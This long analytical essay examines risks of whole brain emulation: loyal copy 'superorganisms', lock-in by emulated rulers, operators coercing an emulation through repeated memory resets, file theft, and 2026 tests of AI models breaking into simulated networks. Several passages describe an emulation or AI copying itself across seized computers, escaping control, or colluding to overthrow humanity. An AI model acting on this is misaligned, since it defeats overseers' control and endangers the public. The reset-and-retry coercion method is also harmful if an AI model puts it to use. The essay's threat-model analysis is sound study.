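Copies of a selfish man would know each other's motives, but that wouldn't be enough for them to trust each other. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how advanced AI could make institutions last, raises this problem for emulations. Much of what people want is for themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness, and the copies could end up in conflict. If the colonel mainly wants to be president, 51 people would want the same job. Copies of someone devoted to a party, a religion or a country would have less to fight over. The most united groups would therefore tend to form around people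 devoted to a cause, which could be a terrible one.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman gives the fullest version of the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and argues that competition would favour such groups over emulations who object to deletion.

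Their first advantage is in everyday work. The group saves an emulation when she is rested and concentrating well, starts a copy from that file for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done, so the copy at work is always at her sharpest. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. For longer jobs, one copy first studies the material, and the group then saves her and starts the working copies from that new file. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. These methods require an enormous number of copies to live only briefly, and a copy who cared mainly about her own life would try to escape.

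Some people already believe that they would survive as long as somebody with their memories and character carried on, so they might agree to be deleted if other copies remained. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, and Shulman supposes that such a soldier might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even a self-interested person has a reason to encourage this attitude before she is copied, because if she cares equally about her two future copies, she does best when they care equally about each other.

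Once copying had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, a group that got slightly more work out of each computer could outbid everyone else for computers, and emulations who insisted on staying alive could no longer pay for the computers they needed. A government could ban the practice, but if economies double within weeks, a country without the ban could soon be rich enough to disarm its neighbours.

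Shulman adds that such a country might be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. People who value their own lives would not strike, but a superorganism might, because it could restart the lost 90 percent on new hardware. If its economy still doubled every month after such a war, a generous assumption, it would recover from the tenfold loss in a little over three months.

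The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. Any emulation with a backup outside the blast area would lose only the time since its last save, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes. So backups, rather than devotion to a group, may make war less frightening. But Hanson expects emulations to fear the destruction war causes even if they don't fear death.

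The economic part of Shulman's argument, like Hanson's wage forecast, fails if emulations are expensive or other AI is cheaper. The political part depends much less on cost, because a ruler would be paying for loyalty rather than output.

In that part, a superorganism puts one emulation through exhaustive tests and staged situations until it is sure of her loyalties, then saves her to a file. It fills the army, the police and the civil service with copies made from that file. Each copy works for a short period and is replaced by a fresh one before her opinions have time to change. Shulman imagines a state with one such copy for every other resident. On the lowest hardware estimate, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run enough copies only for a country of fewer than three million people. For now, a regime would have to keep its copies for senior posts and use cheaper AI for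 surveillance.

### A tyranny or a treaty

Shulman thought this ability could prevent one catastrophe and cause another. Bostrom had warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition might cause people who upload and copy themselves to evolve into something most of us would not want. In Shulman's account, some alterations to an emulation would raise her productivity but might also drive her mad or change her values. In a close race, any group that refused the risky alterations would fall behind, and after enough rounds the population might care about nothing that people today value.

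A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, could stop that race. Superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build, because they can supply any number of officials with the same stable aims. This would reduce the risk of an uncontrolled race, but it would also make a worldwide tyranny that nobody can remove more likely.

Superorganisms might also be able to keep the peace without any of them conquering the rest. Hostile states often can't agree on inspections, because inspectors who look for banned weapons see everything else too. Shulman proposes a joint inspection team of copies from both governments. Any member can raise the alarm alone, and the team's messages are public and too short to hide a code. Regular resets to a saved state make the inspectors forget whatever else they saw. Hanson describes a smaller device called a "safe".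 Two copies go in, one shows the other secret evidence, and only a yes or no comes out.

Human inspectors cannot forget on demand what they have seen, so this would be an advance in arms control. But both sides would have to trust the computers that run the inspectors. Shulman suggests protecting the inspectors with an open-source program that everyone can check, which helps only if the host's computer runs that program.

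### How long a group would hold together

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that copies with shared values would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but doubts that this leads to groups that span the world. In nature and in business, loyalty is stronger in small units, such as teams, than in large ones, such as nations. He also thinks that ordinary contracts could deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree before she is copied that a copy's life will end when it can no longer cover its costs, which requires a calm attitude to death but no devotion to a group.

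His best objection is that a copy who is reset every morning cannot learn from her work. Copies who do learn become different people, and if one has spent five years as a tax lawyer and another as a police chief, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both skills. Sotala and Valpola (2012) note in *Coalescing Minds* that earlier work mostly treats uploads as separate once they have been copied. They share a past but have no special way to pass on what they learn later, so they would have to brief each other like any other colleagues. A superorganism can save a new template after each round of training, as Shulman proposes, but the template will contain only what one copy learned. In any job where the world keeps changing, the group has to give up some competence to keep its copies loyal.

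Nobody knows how quickly copies would grow apart. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, but finds it unclear whether their shared identity would fade gradually or in steps. In *Help Me Imagine* he asked his readers whether copied groups would try to stay alike for as long as possible or immediately try to be different. The hour or the day that copies live in these scenarios is a guess at what would be safe or efficient, and it hasn't been tested directly because nobody has ever copied a person. Faster copies would grow apart in less calendar time, since two copies running at five times natural speed would each live five separate years in one calendar year.

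Copies may also be rivals from the first day, since they are qualified for the same post and, in the colonel's case, all love the same husband. Hanson expects clans to keep their members from competing or arguing, and to send only one member to any social occasion.

Outsiders would also be wary of copy clans. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson compares them to the family clans that industrial societies had to weaken so that people could change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. He expects firms and cities of emulations to watch for clan favouritism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. A government could likewise avoid choosing too many of its generals from one clan. This would be an easy and sensible precaution, but it works only while someone outside the clan appoints the generals.

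An emulation may agree that one of tomorrow's copies will end, then change her mind once she is that copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Members of a superorganism must accept more than the traveller does, because a copy who ends leaves only siblings, none of whom remember her last hours. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, some supporters of emulation hold that every copy immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending one is a death.

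But an organiser doesn't need everyone to agree. He can look for one person who has thought about deletion and doesn't mind it, and her copies will start with the same opinion. One respondent in that survey similarly said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic.

All these objections apply more to decades of rule than to a seizure of power. A coup can be over in days, and the copies would hardly grow apart in that time or forget why they agreed to it.

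### Why human values are not a safeguard

Human values don't guarantee that an emulation would use power well, since every tyrant in history had them too. People differ in how much they want power and in what they would do to keep it. Someone who behaves well among equals, under laws that bind him, may behave quite differently once nobody can refuse him. We can't tell from his past conduct how he would behave in charge of a thousand loyal copies of himself, because he has never been in that position. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that estimated an emulation's hardware needs, concludes that emulations "aren’t obviously more trustworthy than AI".

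Past tyrants also depended on other people and eventually died. Stalin needed generals and policemen who obeyed him, and his successor, Khrushchev, denounced him three years after his death. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An emulated ruler would not age and could keep backups, so he might never need a successor.

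The same analysis mentions an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators fall to coups, revolts or wars well before old age would remove them. Copying would therefore be more useful to a ruler than immortality. If he filled the key posts in the army and the security services with copies of himself, or with other software loyal to him, he would replace the people who usually carry out coups.

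*AGI and Lock-in* also describes how a preserved mind could keep an institution to its founder's wishes long after the world had changed. The institution would store the founder's emulation in many places, with error correction to keep the file from decaying. When a question arose that the founder never considered, it would start a fresh copy, tell it the facts of the case and ask for a ruling. If the briefing might sway the answer, the institution could start several copies, brief each differently and have them debate. A written constitution can't be consulted this way, just as people who disagree about what the Bible implies for modern technology can't ask its writers.

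According to the analysis, an institution could use these methods to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The claim is only that this is feasible, and it assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, which is the hardest part. The analysis gives more confidence that values can be stored than that they can be kept from drifting in use. For example, a founder scanned in 2060 who has to judge a case in 2260 must first learn two centuries of history, which may change his mind. An institution that feared this enough could forbid new ideas, or halt technical progress altogether, so that the founder never faced a situation he had not foreseen.

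### Many instances of one AI model

Most of this argument also applies to AI that isn't an emulation of a human. Shulman had already made it about intelligent software in general in a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copying and "perfect co-operation" among the possible advantages of both emulations and other AI.

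Today's language models already work rather like Shulman's officials. A company can start any number of instances from one stored file, test that file as often as it likes, and normally return an instance to the same starting point for its next task. Two instances with different instructions can still work against each other. *AGI and Lock-in* expects AI built from scratch to give its makers more control over its goals than emulation would. Human goals are partly selfish and change with age, hunger and the company people keep, and a designer doesn't have to reproduce any of this in an AI. But this advantage depends on learning to give an AI the goals its makers intend, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

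Emulations in a copy group would have human self-interest, which can break the group up, and they may have a strong moral claim not to be deleted. Such a group would also especially appeal to rulers, because a dictator could leave instructions to an AI, but only an emulation of himself would let him believe that he was still in power.

### Whom to scan first

An emulation starts with the character of the person scanned, whereas a company can retrain an AI model if it dislikes the model's character. Much depends, then, on who is scanned, and the first emulations may come from very few people. Adrian Kent argues in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that copying one scan many times would very plausibly take fewer resources than scanning many people. Sandberg adds that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, as it was in 8 percent of his scenarios, a few brains may become the templates for many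 emulations. Shulman therefore recommends selecting and testing early emulations for benevolence before competition starts to shape them.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, drew up criteria for choosing whom to upload first, after looking at how NASA picked its first astronauts and how the Human Genome Project found its donors. They want volunteers between 21 and 65 with no brain injury, dementia, serious psychiatric diagnosis or conviction for violence. The ideal candidate is compassionate, has long been content with life and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. Members of the research team and their relatives are excluded because they might feel pressured to volunteer. After two rounds of questionnaires, the finalists would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed.

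That long stay is the best part of the plan, because it is harder to keep up a pretence through months of shared meals than to lie on a questionnaire. But it would show only how people behave when they have little power and know they are being watched. A more basic problem is that the scan destroys the brain. Feygin and colleagues promise donors support for the rest of their lives, but a healthy 30-year-old would have to volunteer to die. People who are already dying seem more likely to come forward, but illness or age would rule out many of them. Whoever pays for the scan may also have other priorities. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers.

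Feygin and colleagues would like to scan several people from different cultures. They think the public would accept emulations more easily if some spoke its language and knew its customs, and that the donors would be less alone. They also prefer to start with a team of AI safety researchers, in case one emulation goes rogue.

The last reason is the most important for safety. If the only emulations are copies of one person and power corrupts her, it will probably also corrupt the copies who might have stopped her. Emulations of several unrelated people could watch one another. But by Shulman's argument, several groups of copies could also end up in the race he fears, so they would be wise to agree on limits before any of them multiplied.

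How many different people are emulated at first may depend more on the order of discoveries than on any selection committee. For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively argue for scanning brains before anyone fully understands them. If scans pile up for years while nobody can run them, many people could be emulated at about the same time once neuroscientists supply the missing knowledge. If the neuroscience were ready first, copies of the first person scanned could take up all the suitable hardware before anyone else was scanned.

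A larger first population would probably also be more varied, but that depends on whose scans are in the archive. If scanning is still very expensive, most of the scans will be of billionaires and people a government thought worth paying to scan.

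## What the operator of the hardware can do to an emulation

A billionaire who pays to have his brain scanned is killed by the scan. Afterward he can think, as an emulation, only while someone keeps a computer running, and that operator has more power over him than a jailer has over a prisoner.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he can withhold it at will. She is less vulnerable if the thing matters less, if other people can also supply it, or if rules limit his discretion. A prisoner depends on the jailer for food and daylight, but he breathes without permission, knows roughly how long he has been inside and can keep his thoughts to himself. Courts, relatives and other guards also make him less vulnerable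 to the jailer. An emulation needs its operator for every moment of thought and may have nobody else to turn to.

Chomanski compares an emulation's dependence on its operator to that of a very small child, except that an emulation has an adult's mind and may never outgrow the dependence. Airline passengers also depend on other people for their survival, but they choose to fly and the flight ends. Someone who volunteers for a scan may choose her operator too, but that operator may later sell the file or go bankrupt.

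### The operator's powers

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) notes that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states. Access also gives control over its speed and senses.

The operator's simplest power is to stop the program. A simulation advances in small steps, and the operator can halt it after one step and run the next a year later. The emulation has no control over this and feels no gap, because nothing in its brain changed during the pause. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic can tell that time has passed from a clock or the dressing on the wound, but an emulation sees only the clocks that the operator shows it.

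An operator can take away an emulation's control over its memories by restarting it from an earlier state. If the operator saves the file on Monday, runs the emulation until Friday and then loads Monday's file, the emulation won't remember the week or sense that it has lost any time. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that uses this to get more work out of an emulation called Emma. She does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so the company has a reason to keep returning her to that state. Emma combines the scans of thousands of volunteers, but an operator could treat an emulation of one person the same way.

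Deletion ends a copy's control over whether it runs, and a deleted copy can't notice anything. How bad deletion is depends on which backups or other copies remain. Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and restored from a backup without its latest memories. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property, but that courts should treat deleting the last one as murder (*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, 2013). The comparison to property damage is more convincing for a copy made a minute ago than for one that has lived apart for five years, since its sibling's backups don't contain those years. An operator can also do harm by deleting only the backup. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that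 this wrongs the person by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup and never finds out.

An operator who copies an emulation without its consent takes away its control over how many copies of it exist. The original doesn't notice, because copying reads its file without changing it. The new copy may not notice either, because it remembers being the original and the operator can start it in an identical virtual room.

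The operator can isolate an emulation by changing its speed. At a hundredth of natural speed, an hour-long phone call would last 36 seconds for the emulation, and its friends would grow old within what felt like months. At five times natural speed, the operator could make it spend five subjective years alone in one calendar year. An emulation can judge its speed only against something outside itself, so if the operator runs a virtual world at the same rate, the clocks in that world will always seem right.

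The operator also supplies everything the emulation sees and hears, and controls whom it can contact. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza write that the manager of a simulated world would have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants, and a god's obligations too. OpenMind often makes Emma believe that she has escaped into the real world, then watches whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies.

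Placing an emulation in a false world is harder than pausing it. *Replication Ethics* raises the question of whether anyone could simulate other people's company without simulating the people. An emulated woman might notice within an hour that her simulated husband is fake. But the operator could then restore her to a point before she noticed, correct the mistake and try again.

### One question, asked a hundred times

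Suppose an operator has an emulation of an engineer who knows the weak points of her country's power grid, and it asks her to list them. If she refuses, the operator can restore her to the moment before it asked, so that she doesn't remember the conversation, and try something else, such as a bribe, a threat or a forged order from her old employer. It can repeat this until an approach works, then keep that version of her and the script that persuaded her.

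If each approach has a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A hundred one-hour conversations would cost about $800,000 at five times natural speed on the 2026 memo's hardware estimate, or about $3,000 at natural speed on Carlsmith's much lower figure.

An operator trying to persuade an emulation needs fewer attempts if it saves her state partway through. Suppose she will give in only after five steps succeed in order, such as believing that the caller is genuine and then that there is an emergency. If each step succeeds one time in ten, an operator that restarts from the beginning after every failure needs 100,000 attempts on average. If it saves her after each success and repeats only the next step, it needs 50. In general, with $k$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$,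 saving reduces the average from $1/p^k$ to $k/p$.

The operator can also find out what changed her mind. *Replication Ethics* assumes that isolated emulations are deterministic, so two runs with the same starting state, surroundings and random numbers will be identical. The operator could then change one sentence of what she is told and know that any difference in her answer came from that sentence. An interrogator can't do this with a biological prisoner, who remembers the last attempt. A script that works once will work on every copy that starts from the same file, as long as nothing else changes.

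Bradley and Saad describe a similar case, in which OpenMind erases Emma's memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again whenever she makes an undesirable choice in a test. The engineer's operator may only need to select among conversations, without altering the engineer's brain.

People normally resist this kind of pressure by remembering it. Someone who has heard nine false stories will be suspicious of the tenth, but the engineer hears the hundredth with no memory of the others. The operator also has no reputation for lying, because only the operator remembers the lies. The engineer might want to ask her sister or a lawyer for advice, but the operator can block the call or impersonate the person she calls.

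The calculation depends on a success rate that nobody knows. The rate may be zero for someone who would rather die than tell, in which case repeated attempts won't help. An engineer who agrees to talk may also lie. The operator could check some of her answers against the real grid, or compare what she says under different approaches, since lies would probably vary more than true answers.

The engineer might protect herself by deciding before the scan how all her copies should behave. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, the copies of a man called LoadBear have no incentive to cooperate with anyone who denies them communications access. An operator who denies it pays for the computing and gets no willing worker. This could deter a careless captor, but a careful one would fake the outside world. A copy of the engineer could demand a digitally signed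 message from a friend, but the operator would also control the software she used to check the signature.

### Captive workers

If the operator finds a script that persuades the engineer to work for it, it can start a thousand copies from her saved state at the moment she agreed. The copy groups that Shulman describes cooperate because their members want the same thing. Captive copies don't have to share their owner's aims, so a ruler could use a scan of any skilled person and wouldn't need to find a devoted follower.

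This endangers everyone else, because people who do a ruler's work can also obstruct him. A government that wants nerve agents needs chemists, and some chemists will resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Captive copies can't resign, and if they strike, the operator can restore them to their state from the morning before. They can't warn the public unless the operator lets them reach it, and even then they may not dare. In the story, OpenMind gives copies of Emma false opportunities to collude with one another or overthrow humanity, and alters those who make the wrong choice. A captive who knew that operators ran such tests might mistake a real journalist for part of a test. By the end, the company is preparing special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

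Captive emulations may also work badly. A chemist who hates her captor could introduce an error that only an equally good chemist would catch. The operator could have several copies do the same job separately and compare the results, but copies from one file might all choose the same sabotage. Frequent resets would keep the chemist from learning the project well enough to be of much use.

It would often be easier to deceive Emma about the purpose of the work. She might believe she was testing a pesticide, or see only a small and harmless part of the problem. OpenMind develops a method for Emma to divide a task among short-lived copies that each solve one part and report back. The deception would work less well on whoever combines the parts, since she would need to understand what they were for.

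Other AI would probably do the same work more cheaply than emulations, whether captive or willing, so large-scale captive labour is one of the less likely dangers. Extracting secrets and impersonating people would be worthwhile far more often, because other AI can't as easily replace what a particular person knows or the trust her colleagues have in her.

### When safety measures are wrongs

An operator with good intentions would want many of the same powers. Shulman's advice to test early emulations before competition shapes them is sensible if a bad one could multiply and do great harm. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual ways of making a powerful system safe could gravely wrong a system that is a person.

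In the paper's story, governments ban AI more advanced than a model called GPT-7 after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and by 2080 emulation looks like the best route to AGI. OpenMind spends just under two years on one stage of testing Emma, an emulation, who lives through about ten million subjective years in that time. At five times natural speed, that would take about a million copies running at once. Seven of the ten wrongs the paper identifies come directly from measures that OpenMind could defend as precautions.

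| What OpenMind does | The wrong |
|---|---|
| Deletes whole copies of Emma during training | Destruction |
| Tests her under bereavement, betrayal and social exclusion | Infliction of suffering |
| Makes her think that a test is the real world | Deception |
| Removes her belief that humans should not dominate AI | Brainwashing |
| Monitors her thoughts, usually without telling her | Surveillance |
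| Keeps her in a secure laboratory and virtual worlds | Confinement |
| Reverses gains in ability that exceed a set limit | Stunting |

The other three are wrongful creation, because OpenMind makes her for its own purposes and can foresee the harm; exploitation, because it sells her labour without fair pay or free consent; and disenfranchisement, because she has no say in the rules she lives under. Disenfranchisement would be hard to fix by giving emulations ordinary human rights, because if every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election by making copies the night before. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also think that current human norms will not always suit digital minds.

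OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that she wouldn't exist without the tests. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from Schwitzgebel: someone who once helped a colleague get a pay rise still wrongs her by punching her in the nose. A pleasant life for a later Emma also doesn't compensate an earlier Emma whom the company deleted. OpenMind could also argue that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

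The danger to humanity is a better defence of confinement, since many people would accept confining an untested Emma if she might kill millions. Bradley and Saad reply that her makers can hardly claim self-defence against a danger they knowingly created, and that they should delay making such systems until they have solved the ethical problems. This is a good answer to a company that could have chosen not to make her, but it is less useful to a government that discovers someone else's emulation already running.

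Consent could be a stronger justification for a copied person than for Emma, whose consent would come from the same training it was supposed to justify. A volunteer can agree to particular tests before she is scanned, and her emulation will remember agreeing. It also shouldn't need the millions of years of adjustment that made Emma coherent, because it is a copy of an adult with settled values. But a test that relies on deception can't be fully explained in advance, and the emulation may change its mind once it is running. Bradley and Saad claim only that whoever makes such a system has to meet all ten challenges, not that ethical treatment is impossible.

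Sandberg's paper on the ethics of emulation starts with animals, which researchers will emulate long before they emulate people. He proposes a principle of analogy, which the bioethics news site BioEdge describes this way: researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. For example, an emulated mouse would get at least the care that a laboratory owes a real one.

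In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg explains why researchers may prefer to think that "it is just a simulation". Believing this saves work and avoids arguments at planning meetings, and people find it painful to change their minds once they have decided that something doesn't matter morally. An operator who makes money from an emulation would have an even stronger motive to believe it.

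### If an emulation would not be conscious

All ten wrongs assume that an emulation may be someone who can be wronged. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, deny this for AI in general. They ask readers to choose which to keep plugged in, an AI that says it is afraid of death or the incubator of a premature baby who can't speak. They would unplug the AI. They argue that only living bodies that maintain themselves have experiences, so a machine can imitate fear without feeling it, and switching it off harms nobody. Their argument would also apply to an emulation that runs on ordinary computers, because it has no living body.

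They reach this conclusion through a metaphysical theory in which experience is fundamental and life is its physical sign, and they accept that evidence alone can't settle which such theory is right. One can doubt that an emulation would be conscious without accepting their theory. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on how brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation that left out this process might behave like the person but feel nothing.

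Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to assign a chance of 50 percent or more that an emulation like Emma would be conscious and have moral interests, and unreasonable on current evidence to go below 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, they argue, her treatment would need to be justified, since airlines and drinks companies may not impose risks anywhere near that high on their customers. Someone convinced by Bekkers and Ciaunica would reject even the 1 percent estimate, so the disagreement is mostly about how much confidence a metaphysical argument can justify.

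If emulations are not conscious, they cannot suffer, and most of the case for giving them rights disappears. Sandberg is agnostic about whether moral status requires experience, so he thinks some of the case might remain. Aaronson would still punish anyone who deleted the last copy of an emulation, because society would lose an irreplaceable store of knowledge.

An unconscious copy of the engineer would be just as dangerous to other people. It would know the same weak points and give in to the same script. It could imitate her voice to her colleagues and reveal what her friends had told her in confidence. Operators might use such copies more freely, because fewer people would object.

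### What protection the law could offer

No emulated person exists yet, so no court has had to decide what one is. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists an emulation's moral status, and who is responsible for its wellbeing, among the questions to settle before the technology matures.

Existing laws fit emulations badly. Neurorights laws aim to protect people's brain activity and the data collected from it. Such a law might stop a company from selling a brain scan, but a rule about data doesn't by itself give an emulated person the right to stay switched on or refuse work. Some US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Unless such a law distinguishes emulated humans from other software, it could deny them personhood too.

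Sandberg proposes strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware would support these rights. Ownership would address the main problem, because an emulation that controlled its own computer would be its own operator, though it would still need someone to supply electricity and repairs.

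Chomanski objects that the officials who enforce such rights would be as fallible as the operators they supervise. Companies that want licences to make emulations could gain control of the licensing. He cites studies that found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and notes that there is little solid evidence that medical research ethics boards protect research subjects. He doubts that most voters would take the trouble to hold the officials to account, though in principle they could.

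He suggests using competition to protect emulations instead. Emulations who earn money could pay rival agencies to protect them, and leave any agency that treated them badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. People could make such arrangements before being scanned, if an emulation counts as the same person. The agencies would have a financial reason to search for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring electricity use, because every captive emulation they freed could become a customer.

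Hiring a protection agency would suit emulations who are already fairly free. A captive has no income of her own and can't call an agency unless the operator allows it. At $40,000 an hour for hardware, even a free emulation might have nothing left to spend on protection. Changing agencies is also riskier for an emulation than for a biological customer, because the old agency may have held her file and she can't be sure it didn't keep a copy.

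## Theft of emulations and of the computers that run them

A careful operator and a good contract protect an emulation only while nobody else has her file. If an intruder breaks into the data centre that runs the engineer and copies her file, she and the original file are unchanged, but the thief can run a second engineer with the same past on another computer. He is then her operator. He can run as many copies of her as his hardware allows and do anything to them that a lawful operator could, without the risk of losing a licence.

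Someone who steals an emulation by copying her leaves the original in place, so her family would not notice her missing as they would after a kidnapping. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. He doubts that slavery would be very profitable, because emulations' wages would be so low. He also expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them. A thief who only wanted a worker could use one of those, so someone who stole a particular person would more likely want her secrets, a ransom or the chance to hurt her.

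### Copying the file

An emulation's file size gives some protection against theft. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. An emulation with one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 22 hours. The 20,000 H100s in the 2026 memo's central estimate hold 1.6 petabytes, which would take 15 days to copy. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying the 1.6 petabytes would take four years, and the engineer would still have enough bandwidth for video calls.

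A limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from driving away with the file on hard disks. About 50 large disks could hold 1.6 petabytes, and four could hold the smaller version. An intruder who takes over the data centre's control software doesn't need to move the file, because he can run her where she is.

The risk also builds up over time, because nobody can undo a theft. If each site that stores her has a 1 percent chance per year of losing a copy to a thief, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft from $n$ sites in 50 years is

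$$1 - 0.99^{50n}$$

The chance of theft is then about 40 percent with one site and 92 percent with five. Keeping backups in more places makes the emulation less likely to be lost in a fire but more likely to be stolen.

### Stealing the computers

A thief also needs a computer to run the stolen emulation. A criminal gang probably couldn't afford to rent the hardware at the memo's figure of $40,000 an hour, but it could steal computing time as well.

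An emulation could also seize computers to run copies of itself. The copies wouldn't have to earn the price of new hardware, so their growth would depend only on how quickly each could seize enough to run another. On the lowest hardware estimate, 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run about 27,000 copies. A single copy would reach that number after roughly 15 doublings, which would take less than four months if each doubling took a week.

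This assumes that every copy succeeds and nobody responds, which is unlikely. Stealing a file leaves the original intact, but a chip running an emulation can't do its owner's work at the same time. One percent of the world's AI chips would rent for about $800,000 an hour, and their owners would notice the loss.

The thief can't easily avoid this by scattering an emulation over thousands of hacked home computers. A message between distant cities takes ten milliseconds or more. If every 0.1-millisecond step of her simulation had to wait for such a message, she would run at a hundredth of natural speed at best. To run her at a useful speed, he would need a large cluster of machines in one building, and there are far fewer such clusters to steal.

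### When attackers have the advantage

In the abstract of *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg say the danger depends on the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their economic property rights in computing time (economists' term for what an owner can keep in practice, whatever the law says), but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

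A government normally judges a rival's strength partly by counting what it owns, such as ships or factories. If computing time is easy to steal, a small country with few computers could suddenly run a large workforce of emulated weapons designers on other countries' machines. Every large data centre would become a possible weapon for whoever seized it first, so governments would be tempted to strike early or to bomb data centres they couldn't protect. If owners could keep control of their computers, a country's hardware would limit its emulated population, and its neighbours could roughly count that hardware.

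One scenario in the paper is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, a participant pointed out that such scenarios could be worse if other AI arrived well before emulation, because it could probably hack or enslave an emulated human relatively easily. A science-fiction forum is not an authority on security, but most forecasts now place other AI before emulation.

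Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness depends on whether operators can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, open research and software would make the technology safer. If insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to expect that operators could secure the computers, so they tentatively recommended developing emulation through open science and free software.

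Publishing emulation software lets outsiders, including people about to be scanned, look for faults and back doors. It also lets several countries keep pace with one another, which makes a secret lead less likely. The published code is of little use to a thief who can't get a person's file or the computers to run it. If he can get both, the software may be the only other thing he needs. A project could publish its software and still guard people's scans.

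### AI intruders in 2026

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network called The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI later built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

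AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. Both models did original security research along the way, which AISI hadn't seen before. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* puts the cost of that run at $50, whereas five hours of an emulated hacker's time would cost $200,000 on the memo's figures. Anyone who wanted to steal an emulation, or computers to run one, would therefore use other AI, and an emulation that wanted to escape could do the same without knowing anything about hacking.

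The test was in some ways easier than a real break-in, because no human team defended the network and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, warned against taking them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

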